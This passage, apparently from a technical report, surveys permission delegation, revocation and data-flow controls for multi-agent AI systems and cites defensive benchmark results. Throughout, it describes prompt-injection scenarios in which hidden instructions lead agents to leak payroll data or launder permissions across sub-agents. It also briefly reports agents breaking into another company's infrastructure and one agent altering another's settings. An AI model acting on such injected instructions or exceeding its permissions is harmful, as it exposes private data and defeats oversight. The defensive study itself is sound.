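| What the agents share | How the sub-agent gains permissions | How to separate them |
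|---|---|---|
| Process | its tools' code can read the orchestrator's token from memory | run the tools' code in another process |
| Files | it can open saved passwords and private keys | give it its own account or container |
| Environment variables | a new process normally receives a copy of its parent's variables, which often include service passwords | start it with only the variables it needs |
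| Login to a service | the service applies the shared account's permissions | give each agent its own credential |

A separate process alone isn't enough if the agents still share an account.

Another approach is to keep service passwords away from agents. Zhou and Zhang describe systems in which an intermediary holds the passwords, checks the agent's grant and carries out the matching operation. An attacker who compromises a reading agent then finds no password to steal. But the intermediary has broad access, so it can become a confused deputy if it doesn't limit each request to the scope of the agent that made it.

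*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, by Krti Tallam, cites a 90-day healthcare deployment of nine agents that combined isolated containers, a credential proxy for the agents and a list of permitted network destinations. Automated security testing of that deployment still produced four high-severity findings.

### Cancelling after the research agent has delegated

Suppose Maria cancels her task just after the research agent has delegated to the reading agent. The orchestrator, the research agent and the reading agent now each hold a valid token. There are four common ways to withdraw them:

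| Method | Delay before calls stop | Load | If the network fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short expiry | up to the token's remaining life | agents must keep renewing their tokens | calls continue until expiry, then legitimate work stops too |
| Revocation list stored at each enforcement point | up to the time between updates | one download per update, however many calls agents make | the list goes stale |
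| Online check with the issuer | about one network round trip | one query for every call | the enforcement point must refuse every call or permit calls unchecked |
| Cascading revocation | the time needed to reach every descendant | a search through the delegation records at each cancellation | agents beyond the break keep their permissions |

Cascading revocation determines which agents lose their permissions, while the other methods determine when that takes effect, so operators usually need a combination. AATs make this easy because the reading agent has to present the whole chain with each call. If the orchestrator's token is on the revocation list, the enforcement point can refuse the call without a record of the tokens below it in the chain. However, the list still has to reach the enforcement point. *SoK* (2024), a review of identity systems in which people hold their own credentials,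 notes that an offline service can verify signatures but can't confirm that a credential is still valid.

Some systems send cancellations out immediately instead of waiting for enforcement points to check for them. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a design that keeps each agent's private key in secure hardware and destroys it when the company's login service sends a revocation message. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes another approach, in which a child's credentials work only while its parent regularly proves that it is still running. If the orchestrator stops, its descendants lose their permissions within a known time, and nobody has to track down those agents. A brief network failure between parent and child could also cut off legitimate work.

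### Calls possible before a token expires

The number of calls an agent can still make after a cancellation is its speed multiplied by the time its token keeps working. If the research agent has delegated to four reading agents, each makes five calls a second, and their tokens have 300 seconds left, the total is

4 × 5 × 300 = 6,000 calls.

With 60 seconds left, the agents could make 1,200 calls. If each token instead allowed only 50 more calls, they could make at most 200 in total, however fast they worked.

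Parakhin (2026) argues for such call budgets in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*. Parakhin, an engineer at the identity company Okta, simulated one agent that makes 100 calls per tick (a unit of simulated time) and keeps working after the issuer revokes its permission.

| Method | Setting | Calls after revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | 60 ticks | 6,000 |
| Periodic check | every 23 ticks | 2,400 |
| Revocation message | 5 ticks to arrive | 500 |
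| Call budget | 50 calls | 50 |

The simulation does the same multiplication as the example above, so its results illustrate the formulas and aren't evidence about real systems. The 120-fold difference between the first and last rows depends on the chosen settings, since a token that lasted half a tick would also allow only 50 calls. The periodic-check figure assumes a network delay of one tick, but the scenario specifies five, and using five would raise the limit to 2,800.

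Budgets help less when agents are slow. In Parakhin's banking scenario, with ten slower agents and three levels of delegation, a budget of 60 calls allowed an average of 32.3 unauthorised calls, compared with 29.9 for expiry and 14.9 for revocation messages. In a third scenario, periodic checks allowed 10.8 unauthorised calls and revocation messages allowed 108, because the agents checked often and the messages travelled slowly.

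A call budget also delays each call that needs a trip to the issuer, which is 2% of calls with a budget of 50 and 10% with a budget of ten. The enforcement points must share a count of the calls made. As with Muruaga's ceilings, separate budgets for several sub-agents can add up to more than the intended total. Even within the limit, a compromised agent may choose the 50 most damaging calls.

### Agents that serve more than one task

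Cancelling every descendant of Maria's task can stop work that she never authorised and has no reason to end. If an indexing agent works for both her research agent and a colleague's audit, a simple cascade from her task would stop its work for both. A cascade limited to the company's own systems may also leave a supplier's agent running further down the chain.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define the correct result by comparing the delegation graph before and after a cancellation. If *G* is the graph, *e* the cancelled delegation and reach(*G*) the set of agents that some valid chain connects to an original grant, the agents that should lose their permissions are

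reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* without *e*).

The sign \ means everything in the first set that is not in the second. The indexing agent stays active because the audit still connects it to a grant. If Maria and her colleague cancel together, the system has to remove both delegations before it compares the graphs. If it handled each cancellation separately, the other delegation would keep the agent active.

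Liu, Yu and Jiang replayed cancellations on 500 recorded runs of LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows. A simple cascade wrongly cut off a shared agent in 320 cases, and VERA preserved the agent in all 320. The runs covered 25 combinations of workflow and input, 13 of which included shared agents, so they don't show how common sharing is in ordinary use.

Another risk of leaving the indexing agent active is that it might use its permission for the audit to finish Maria's cancelled request. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) therefore require an agent that stays active to switch explicitly to a grant that is sufficient without the cancelled one. The agent must also meet this requirement for each piece of work, or it could use the audit's permission for a search that only Maria wanted.

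### Work in progress and effects that remain

Revoking every token doesn't stop work that another service has already accepted. In an example from Zhu and Wang, a task queues a message and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The operator then cancels the task, receives confirmation, revokes the token and sees the agent's process end, but a remote worker can still pick up the message and complete the reservation. Cancellation in MCP and A2A is only a request to stop, so a confirmation doesn't guarantee that the work has ended.

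The protocol first stops anyone from issuing new permissions under the cancelled grant. It then installs a barrier at each service that can carry out an action, and accounts for messages travelling between services. If a service can't provide the necessary evidence, the result is "indeterminate", even after a timeout. In scripted tests without real providers, a scheduled action still happened late in the runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only retired the grant. The runs that also used barriers blocked it.

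No method can recall an email that has left the company, and revocation doesn't remove information an agent has already read. If the reading agent has returned the figures, they remain in the research agent's conversation. The company can delete that conversation and block further messages, but it can't take back what the colleague has seen. Tallam recommends a record that links every result to its sources, so investigators can find all later work that depends on an improper access. That work is harder to find when the chain is long or has many branches.

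### Permissions that lapse during a task

A permission can end without anyone cancelling the task. Maria may move to another department while her agents are working, or the company may reclassify the report. Tallam distinguishes three times at which a system can check whether access is still valid:

- A check at the start is simple, but agents may continue to open data after the person has lost access.
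- A check at each access prevents this, but the task may fail halfway and leave partial work to undo.
- A check at the end prevents the system from delivering a result the person may no longer see, but the agents may have done all the work for nothing.

If Maria loses access after the reading agent has opened the report, a check at the next access can't affect the figures already extracted, but a check at the end can keep them out of the summary. Tallam treats when to check as a policy decision for each organisation, but also requires a check at every retrieval, so a company that follows Tallam can't rely on the starting check alone.

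Tallam also reports failures from one company's production system that involved no attacker. When a gateway could not connect a user's session to a particular workspace, it silently gave the session access beyond that workspace. In another case, the system reported that a user had entered a workspace although the restriction had not taken effect. The engineers fixed both by making the request fail whenever the restriction could not be applied. A sub-agent's token service needs the same rule, because falling back to the orchestrator's token would let the task continue with unintended permissions.

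A permission may also outlast its purpose. PORTICO addresses this by withdrawing a coding agent's access when a stage of work ends. In the tests in *Lingering Authority*, it rejected all ten attempts to reuse a permission after the stage ended. A comparison system with the same grants but no withdrawal allowed all ten, although the two systems performed equally well until then.

### The part of a scope that an agent may use now

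Cancelling permissions is a drastic response if the operator only suspects that something is wrong. Agent-ZTA, the model that Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, propose, separates the scope an agent received, *D*, from the part it may use at time *t*, *E*(*t*). As in Zhang and Zhang's scheme, the usable part can shrink and recover within a fixed limit:

*E*(*t*) ⊆ *D*.

Suppose the reading agent may read the report and save notes, and a monitoring system reports that the orchestrator's software has been behaving oddly. The operator's policy might then stop the agent from saving notes but still let it read the report. The agent's token would stay the same, and the agent could save notes again if the orchestrator recovered.

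If the reading agent encounters a hidden instruction, its findings may also mislead the agents above it, the research agent and the orchestrator. Agent-ZTA marks their work on that branch for reassessment, without treating either agent as compromised everywhere. It can also put the branch into a restricted mode called jail, which might allow it to read diagnostic files but not to write, publish or delegate. A separate branch that handles the second-quarter report continues normally if it doesn't depend on the affected one. If a required report on an agent's condition is missing, the system refuses the operation.

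Khan and Syed present rules, proofs and worked examples but no tests. The model depends on outside software to detect problems, so it doesn't respond to attacks that the software misses. False alarms can stop legitimate work, and an attacker might cause them by planting obvious injections in documents. Khan and Syed also accept that an ordinary policy engine could make similar decisions if someone supplied it with information about the whole chain.

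AgentCap includes a simpler mechanism that reacts to each agent's own behaviour. An agent starts with a trust score of 0.8, and each refusal or abnormal result reduces the score by 30%. Three in a row lower it to 0.560, then 0.392, then 0.274. Under the default settings, the agent loses permission to write after the second, and after the third it loses all its permissions and goes into a sandbox. A normal result closes only 1% of the gap between the score and 1, so after a single refusal an agent needs 79 normal results to return to 0.8. A reading agent that was refused three times when it asked for an appendix it legitimately needed could therefore be shut out of the task.

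### Limits on the length of a chain

AgentCap's rule that *d* must fall at every hop also guarantees that every chain ends. Its example policy sets the maximum at three. This limits the number of signatures the gateway must check and stops a faulty agent from delegating endlessly. It also keeps chains short enough for people to investigate, which matters because recovery becomes harder with each hop, as Tallam notes.

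A limit on delegation depth doesn't cap the number of agents or narrow their permissions. If each agent creates ten others, three levels of delegation produce 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 sub-agents.

Karp (2026) argues in *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern* that limits on further delegation often make systems less secure. His main example is a user who can read and change a database but has reached the delegation limit. The user wants a program they don't fully trust to run one query. The user can't give it a read-only token, because that would be another delegation, so they may give it their own credential instead. The program can then change the database, and its actions look the same as the user's in the log.

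Karp argues that preventing people from sharing credentials doesn't solve this, because the user can still pass on the program's requests. He also objects that whoever sets the limit has to know how other organisations do their work. A limit of three delegations may suit a supplier today but break its service when it adds a security approval step.

Karp would replace the block with a request such as "Please do not delegate", or with a stated policy. People could break the rule if they gave a reason, and the logged exceptions would show where the rule needed to change. He draws on years of consulting and gives no measurements, but the database example follows from the block itself, because a limit on further tokens also prevents the holder from making a narrower token.

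Chain limits control runaway delegation and keep verification and investigation manageable, while Karp is concerned with what cooperative people do when a rule prevents them from finishing their work safely. His assumption that most people want to follow the policy doesn't hold for an agent influenced by a hidden instruction. But a hard limit doesn't fully contain that agent either, because the agent can act on another program's behalf without creating a token.

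An operator could meet both concerns by recording an exception when a chain passes its usual length and refusing further delegation only at a much higher limit. The subset check would apply to every delegation, and a separate limit could cap the total number of agents. Karp's written reasons would help staff adjust the usual length later, but the enforcement point shouldn't rely on them because a misled agent can invent a convincing reason.

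## Risks that remain when every sub-agent's permissions are narrow

The subset check compares one child's permissions with one parent's. Some harms arise only from a combination of several agents or several calls, so they can happen even if every delegation in a chain passes the check.

### One agent reads and another sends

Suppose Maria also wants a page on the company's finances for its bank. The orchestrator has permission to mail the bank and to read the payroll so it can work out staff costs. It creates a payroll agent that can only read the payroll and a mail agent that can only mail the bank. Because of a hidden instruction or a mistake, the payroll agent returns every salary instead of the total. The orchestrator includes the list in the text it gives the mail agent, which sends it to the bank. This happens even though both sub-agents had narrower scopes than the orchestrator and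 both calls were permitted.

In *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*, Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues (2026) point out that checks on individual tools miss violations that come from combining tools. *ChainCaps* (2026) uses the term "permission laundering" for when an agent reads a confidential document, summarises it and sends the summary to an outside address, passing the check at every step.

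Dividing the work can make the danger harder to notice. A reviewer would probably object to a single agent that could read the payroll and mail outsiders, but might approve the payroll agent and the mail agent separately. The division does give the company a place to check for salaries, because they can reach the mail agent only through the orchestrator.

### Three limits of 100 dollars

Suppose an orchestrator has 100 dollars left to spend on market data and creates three sub-agents, each with a limit of 100 dollars. Each limit is no higher than the orchestrator's, so all three delegations pass the subset check. Together the sub-agents can spend 300 dollars. If *b* is the parent's budget and *b*ᵢ the budget of child *i*, the check establishes that

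*b*ᵢ ≤ *b* for every child *i*,

but the company needs

*b*₁ + *b*₂ + *b*₃ ≤ *b*.

The gap grows with each level of delegation. If each of the three sub-agents created three more on the same terms, those nine could together spend 900 dollars.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao compare budgets in the same way, since AgentCap's delegation rule lets a child's call budget equal its parent's. The problem also affects data. Ten sub-agents that may each read 5,000 customer records can read 50,000 between them. Surapani and colleagues name "aggregation bounds" and runtime enforcement as the two main unsolved problems in agent authorization.

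One solution is a shared counter that tracks the total money spent and reserved. Before a sub-agent buys anything, the payment service sends the price to the counter, which reserves that amount unless it would bring the total above 100 dollars. The counter has to check the total and reserve the money in one indivisible step, or two purchases of 60 dollars could both pass before either was recorded. After the payment, the counter marks the money as spent. If the payment fails, it releases the reservation.

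A token alone cannot enforce a limit on total spending, because its text stays the same however often its holder presents it. *EP Bounded Capabilities* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, gives the example of an agent that may buy certain supplies up to a total price without human approval for each purchase. The draft requires both a signed grant and a shared record that survives retries and restarts. Without that record, the draft calls the signed grant "replayable budget metadata".

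The counter delays every purchase by at least one exchange of messages, and an outage of the counter stops all spending. If a payment service doesn't reply, the counter has to keep the money reserved until somebody finds out whether the payment went through. The other sub-agents can't use that money in the meantime.

The orchestrator can avoid the delay by dividing the budget in advance, but some of the money may then go unused. Suppose three sub-agents each get 33 dollars of a 100-dollar budget, and they turn out to need 50, 20 and 10. The 50-dollar purchase fails, even though the total needed is only 80. After the other two sub-agents have finished, 70 dollars remain, but no sub-agent can spend more than 33 of them.

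A compromise is to let sub-agents draw money from the counter in small batches:

| Method | Contact with the counter | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shared counter | before every purchase | delay, and no spending during an outage |
| Equal shares, fixed in advance | none | a large purchase can fail while money remains |
| Batches of 10 dollars | once per batch | each sub-agent may hold up to 10 dollars it doesn't need |

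Dividing the budget works only if some component outside the model adds up the shares. A misled orchestrator that signs its own tokens can issue three tokens for 100 dollars each, and a shop that receives one chain can't see the other two. Since each AAT chain includes the root token, a single payment service could total the spending under each root. Several shops would again need a shared counter to track that total.

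### Asking an agent that has the permission

Suppose the personnel department runs its own payroll agent, which answers questions from other agents in the company. A hidden instruction in the third-quarter report leads Maria's reading agent to request every employee's salary, supposedly to check a figure. The payroll agent accepts the request as legitimate, uses its own permission to open the payroll, and sends back the list. The reading agent now has every salary, although it still has permission to read only one file. Neither agent passed the other a token, so there is no delegation for the subset rule to check.

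The difference between permission and authority explains the result. The reading agent's permission never covered the payroll, but its authority did, because it could cause another agent to read the file and return the contents. If *C*(*q*) is the set of permissions that agent *q* holds, and contacts(*p*) contains *p* and every agent that *p* can influence directly or through others, then the requests that *p* can bring about lie within

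the union of *C*(*q*) for every *q* in contacts(*p*).

This is an upper limit, because a payroll agent that refused all requests for individual salaries would give the reading agent no additional authority over those salaries.

If an agent can influence only the other agents in Maria's chain, their combined permissions stay within her first grant, because each agent's permissions do. The personnel department's agent is outside her chain and gets its permissions from another grant, so by persuading it, the reading agent can gain access to data that Maria isn't allowed to see.

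In Khan and Syed's threat model, a compromised agent may try to induce agents further down the chain to misuse permissions they already hold. The attacker doesn't have to forge anything to do this. In an attack that Rehberger demonstrated, one agent went further and changed another's settings.

Delegation records may also omit some of an agent's interactions with other agents, because agents that share a channel can influence each other even if neither has delegated to the other. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents communicated through shared channels and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

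Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy still works for direct requests. The payroll agent can require a token from whoever asks and open the file with that token instead of its own permission. The reading agent has no token for the payroll file, so its request fails.

A sub-agent's influence is harder to control when it comes through the information it reports. For example, a reading agent might tell an orchestrator with payroll access that a summary will be misleading without individual salaries. If the orchestrator then looks them up, it uses its own valid permission. Surapani and colleagues propose that the enforcement point check, at each call, both what authority the delegation provides and whether the content that prompted the call should be allowed to trigger it. The second check requires the system to know where that content came from.

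### A record of earlier actions

Muruaga addresses harmful combinations with a method called composition closure. The enforcement point records every type of action that agents carry out in a session, and their order. A session is one task and the whole delegation chain that works on it. Before permitting a call, the enforcement point checks whether it would complete a prohibited combination with anything in the record.

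Suppose Maria's scope prohibits the pair "read + mail outside". The example with the bank would then go as follows:

1. The payroll agent asks to read the payroll. The record is empty, so the enforcement point permits the call and records "read".
2. The mail agent asks to mail the bank. The record contains "read", so the enforcement point refuses.

This check detects something that the subset check misses because the two agents share one record, even though they have separate tokens. The order of the actions in a pair does not matter. If the mail agent had written to the bank first, the payroll agent could no longer have read the file.

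A prohibited pair in an agent's scope also applies to the sub-agents below it, but not to the agents above it or in other branches of the chain. A pair that should apply to the whole task therefore has to be in Maria's scope.

Some attacks avoid every prohibited pair. In one of Muruaga's tests, an agent reads confidential data, writes it somewhere else and then sends it to an internal recipient. Agents often need to read files and send internal messages, so prohibiting that pair would block a lot of ordinary work. The system can instead prohibit the ordered sequence "read, write, send internally". It refuses the action that would complete the sequence, even if the agents take other actions in between.

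Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's tokens also have a field for groups of actions that an agent may not combine.

The record lists types of action, not the data involved. Once any agent has read any file, even a public price list, the prohibited pair stops the whole chain from mailing outsiders. That would make Maria's task for the bank impossible, so the system lifts a prohibited pair when the task's statement of intent, written before the session starts, explicitly authorises both types of action. But then the mail agent can also send the payroll, so tasks that need both actions lose the protection. Prohibited ordered sequences can't be lifted this way.

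### What the soundness theorem assumes

Muruaga proves a result called Composition Soundness. Suppose the company prohibits certain outcomes, such as data leaving the company, and each outcome requires particular pairs of action types. If the list of prohibited pairs contains at least one required pair for each outcome, no sequence of permitted actions can produce a prohibited outcome.

Suppose, for contradiction, that a sequence produced a prohibited outcome. It must have included both actions of some listed pair. When an agent requested the later action, the earlier one was already in the record, so the enforcement point would have refused it. The same reasoning covers ordered sequences.

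The proof is this simple because the difficult part is in the assumptions:

- The list is complete. Someone has thought of every prohibited outcome and of the actions that lead to it.
- The enforcement point makes its checks one at a time. If one gateway permits the payroll agent to read while another permits the mail agent to send, each may find an empty record.
- The list stays the same during the session.
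- The harm takes at least two actions. A single harmful action has to be stopped by the agent's scope.

The system also has to assign each tool to the right type of action. If a tool for publishing documents counts as "write", a rule against combining "read" with "mail outside" won't block it.

Making the checks one at a time adds little delay on a single machine. All six checks together took a median of 0.05 ms on an idle laptop, excluding network delay. A company with several gateways would need them to share one record, and would face the same choice between delay and waste as with a shared budget.

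To help make the list complete, Muruaga describes a procedure for writing it. The staff first group tools by type of action and list the outcomes they want to prevent. They then work out the shortest sequence of actions that leads to each outcome, and calculate the share of outcomes that the list covers. For AgentDojo's office domain, which has 32 tools in eight groups, the procedure produced seven pairs and eight ordered sequences. For the travel domain, which has 28 tools, it produced only three pairs and four sequences. The length of the list depends on the number of outcomes to prevent, so adding a tool doesn't necessarily lengthen it.

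### Intent checks and approvals

A single narrow permission is enough for many harmful actions. For example, an agent with permission to change calendar entries can cancel all of Maria's meetings. To catch such actions, Muruaga's system compares each call with the statement of intent, which describes the task and lists the resources and types of action it involves, as well as any resources that agents must not touch. Prohibitions override everything else. Whoever starts the session chooses whether the system refuses calls that don't match the statement or permits them and records the mismatch.

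The system also gives each action an impact score, based on factors similar to those in a resource's blast score. Actions that score above a set threshold need human approval. Each approval works once, for one action with its exact arguments, so an agent can't use approval for one payment to make another.

### Results on InjecAgent and ASB

Muruaga used the 1,054 attacks in InjecAgent to test composition closure without running a model. The suite provides the agent's earlier steps, so the program only has to permit or block the attacker's call. Without protection, every call goes through, so every attack counts as a success.

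| Attack | No protection | Complete list | One pair missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data stealing (544 cases) | 100% | 0% | 39.9% |
| Direct harm (510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% | 82.0% |
| All attacks | 100% | 29.2% | 60.2% |

Data stealing involves obtaining information and then sending it, so checking the record can catch it. The direct-harm attacks that remained were single actions within the agent's scope, and stopping them would require checking the arguments, such as the recipient of a payment. The list of pairs also needs to be complete, since removing one pair let through about 217 of the 544 data-stealing attacks (last column).

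The results on ASB show that a tool in the wrong group can do as much damage as a missing pair. With the complete list, the system stopped all 200 disruptive attacks but only 140 of the 200 stealthy ones. The other 60 used two kinds of data-export tool, which the classification for this test had grouped under "write". A pair already on the list would have blocked these attacks if the tools had been grouped with those that send data outside.

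### Inserted attack calls on AgentDojo

Muruaga's AgentDojo test inserted attack calls as if the model had already been fooled. It used Claude Haiku 4.5 and 609 combinations of a task and an attack, leaving out attacks for which AgentDojo specifies no tool call to insert.

| Attack | Without the system | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out (range over four domains) | 75–100% | 0% |
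| Destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulation, such as false calendar entries | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Some inserted attacks failed even without protection because AgentDojo scores attacks by the final state of the whole task. An inserted call may run before the agent has the data the call needs, in which case the call does no harm.

Composition closure caused only some of these reductions. In the office domain, the approval and intent checks also helped block outgoing mail. The intent check accounted for most of the reduction in destruction and manipulation.

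Eighteen attacks still succeeded. In 14 of them, the attacker's action had the same type as one the task needed. If Maria asked an agent to add a meeting to her calendar, the intent check would not distinguish that entry from a false one. In the other four, an agent deleted a file because nobody had prohibited the pair "read + delete". By the paper's measure, the office domain's list covered 100% of the prohibited outcomes, but that measure counts only the outcomes someone wrote down, so it cannot detect missing ones.

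The inserted call always comes right after the agent's first legitimate call, so it doesn't represent an attacker who waits, learns from refusals or spreads an attack over many turns. Muruaga wrote a separate set of 24 attack variants, some of which used these tactics, and the system blocked 23. The other variant read the data in one session and sent it in another. Each session has its own record, so neither record contained both steps.

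### The cost in completed tasks

The protection also stops some legitimate work. Muruaga measured this in separate runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the strict setting, the system refused every action that needed approval, while in the interactive setting, a simulated person approved such actions if no other check had failed. The table shows the share of user tasks that agents completed.

| Domain | Without the system | Strict | Interactive |
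|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 96.2% | 81.5% | 86.7% |
| Banking | 68.8% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| Travel | 59.8% | 55.7% | 60.0% |
| Slack | 73.0% | 56.5% | 60.0% |

The overall drop was 13.9 percentage points in the strict setting and 8.6 in the interactive one, which assumes somebody is always available to answer. Travel tasks lost almost nothing when the simulated person could approve actions, but Slack tasks still lost 13 points, so most of the Slack refusals came from checks that no approval could override.

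Muruaga's system and hand-written Progent policies both stopped every attack in the domains where results were available. Agents completed 88.5% of office tasks with Progent and 86.7% with Muruaga's system. On banking tasks, they completed 59.7% with Progent and 58.8% with Muruaga's system. On these tests, at least, keeping a record of combinations worked no better than Progent's limits on each call.

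### The missing delegation chains

AgentDojo and InjecAgent test single agents, so neither contains a real delegation chain. When a single agent reads a file and then tries to mail it, one enforcement point receives both requests and can easily keep a single record of them. The results are good evidence that the system can block listed combinations by one agent, but not that it can do so when different sub-agents carry out the two actions.

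The evidence for delegation consists of the theorem and Muruaga's 99 artificial chains. In some of these chains, agents at different hops try to complete a prohibited combination, which tests whether the program passes the record from one hop to the next. These cases don't test whether a company can maintain one record when its sub-agents run on several machines, or when one of them belongs to a supplier with its own gateway.

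All the agents in a session add to the same record, so one agent's action may prevent another from doing unrelated work. For example, once one sub-agent reads the third-quarter report, another can no longer mail a public brochure to a customer. A task divided among ten agents may well lose more than the 8.6 points measured with one agent, but nobody has tested this.

### Following the data

A system that tracks the data itself can avoid refusing the brochure. The general method, information-flow control, attaches a label to each piece of data and restricts where data with that label may go. *SPA* (2026) distinguishes confidentiality labels, which keep sensitive data away from people who aren't allowed to see it, from integrity labels, which keep untrusted data from influencing important actions. The payroll would have a high confidentiality label, and the supplier's page in the third-quarter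 report would have a low integrity label.

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues published in 2025, gives an agent's current context both kinds of label. As *SPA* explains, the system combines the labels of everything the agent has seen and checks each tool call against the result. If the orchestrator had read the supplier's page, its context would count as untrusted. A policy could then block it from looking up salaries, even though it has permission. This addresses cases where a sub-agent influences a more privileged agent through its findings.

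*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, which Muruaga describes as separating control flow from data flow. Control flow is the choice of which tools to call and in what order, while data flow is the movement of values through those calls. In Maria's task, her request would determine the steps: read the report, extract the figures, write a summary and mail it to one colleague. The report's text could supply the figures but could not add a step or a recipient. CaMeL also uses capabilities to prevent data from reaching destinations where it isn't allowed.

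This separation deals with the cause of many attacks, because an instruction hidden in the data is still treated as data. It doesn't check whether the data is true, so a false figure in the report would still end up in the summary. It also makes some legitimate tasks difficult. If Maria asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email, for example, the text of the email has to determine the steps. Muruaga's comparison of defences includes no data-stealing rate for CaMeL, so it doesn't show which approach protects better.

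CapChain, by Choong, Hsieh and Leu (2026), is designed for agents that work on shared data. According to Khan and Syed, it gives each agent tokens for particular fields of the shared state, keeps a verifiable record of where data came from, and applies the tokens' limits when it merges the agents' changes. In Maria's case, the shared state might contain "salaries", "staff total" and "summary". The payroll agent could fill in the first two fields, while the mail agent could read only the summary. Limiting access by field prevents the accidental sharing that occurs when every agent receives the same context object.

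Khan and Syed note that CapChain controls which fields agents may share but not which tools they may call, so an operator would still need an enforcement point for tools. A field's name also doesn't guarantee its contents. An orchestrator that may read "salaries" and write "summary" can copy salary data into the summary, unless the system uses its record of where data came from to restrict the summary as well.

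*ChainCaps* applies such a restriction to every value. Each piece of data carries a list of the destinations it may reach. When a tool combines several pieces, the result may go only to destinations that all of their lists include:

| Data | Permitted destinations |
|---|---|
| Payroll | finance folder, personnel system |
| Third-quarter report | finance folder, Maria's colleague, the bank |
| Summary based on both | finance folder |

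The mail agent could not send this summary to the bank, no matter how many agents had handled it. *ChainCaps* in effect applies attenuation to data, because a value's list of allowed destinations can shrink as the value moves but never grow. These lists are also more specific than a label such as "secret", since they can allow a document to be saved in a folder but not mailed.

Tracking data doesn't replace other limits, because a rule about where data may go has little effect on an agent that deletes it. Muruaga simulated a simple version that blocks outside messages once a session has touched sensitive data. On InjecAgent, 1.7% of data-stealing attacks succeeded, close to the 0% for composition closure, but 59.2% of direct-harm attacks did too. On ASB, 60% of disruptive attacks succeeded, compared with none for composition closure. Muruaga modelled the simulation on an existing system,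 SEAgent, but left out part of its design, and SEAgent's own developers report that no data-stealing attacks succeeded.

### The cost of cautious labels

Labels are hard to use with language models because nobody can reliably tell which inputs affected an output. If the orchestrator has seen the payroll and then writes a sentence about office rent, that sentence may reveal something about the salaries. A cautious system therefore labels everything the orchestrator writes afterward as sensitive, along with everything written by any agent that receives this text. This is called label creep, and it can eventually block most of the work.

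Gregory and colleagues measured label creep in a simulation. They generated artificial tasks in which some tool calls depended on the results of others, divided the calls among agents and marked some of them as sensitive. An agent that handled sensitive data stayed sensitive for the rest of the task, even if it only passed the data on. The measure of lost usefulness was

loss = sensitive tool calls ÷ all tool calls,

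where a sensitive call either introduces sensitive data or comes from an agent that already has some. The researchers then compared each arrangement of agents with an ideal one, in which agents sent data directly to whichever agent needed it.

Central orchestrators made label creep worse. With five working agents, 20 tool calls and four sensitive ones, sending everything through one orchestrator added about 5 percentage points to the loss. A tree of managers added about 4, and a ring about 3. A central orchestrator picks up the label as soon as it forwards one sensitive result, then spreads it to agents that have nothing to do with the payroll. Arrangements with more direct links had smaller losses. The correlation between link density and loss reached −0.96, but it is based on only nine arrangements.

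Direct links between agents are harder to supervise. Using more agents reduced the loss, because each handled fewer calls and was less likely to encounter sensitive data, but in densely linked arrangements the number of links to monitor grew with the square of the number of agents. If every agent can contact every other, five agents have 10 links and 20 have 190.

Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents also reduced the loss, which further supports narrow scopes. If only the payroll agent can open personnel files, the other agents are less likely to become sensitive. The benefit depends on what the payroll agent returns. A cautious system would label even a single figure for total staff costs as sensitive and refuse to let the mail agent send it to the bank.

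The simulation used no language model and counted calls at risk of refusal rather than failed tasks, so its percentages don't predict how much work a company would lose. Gregory and colleagues conclude that a better arrangement of agents can reduce label creep but can't prevent it. Systems also need declassification, a controlled way to lower a label. Maria could read the finished page, confirm that it contains only the total, and release it to the bank. If she had to do this many times a day, she might start releasing pages without reading them. The company could give the job to an agent instead, but a hidden instruction could lead that agent to release the salaries.
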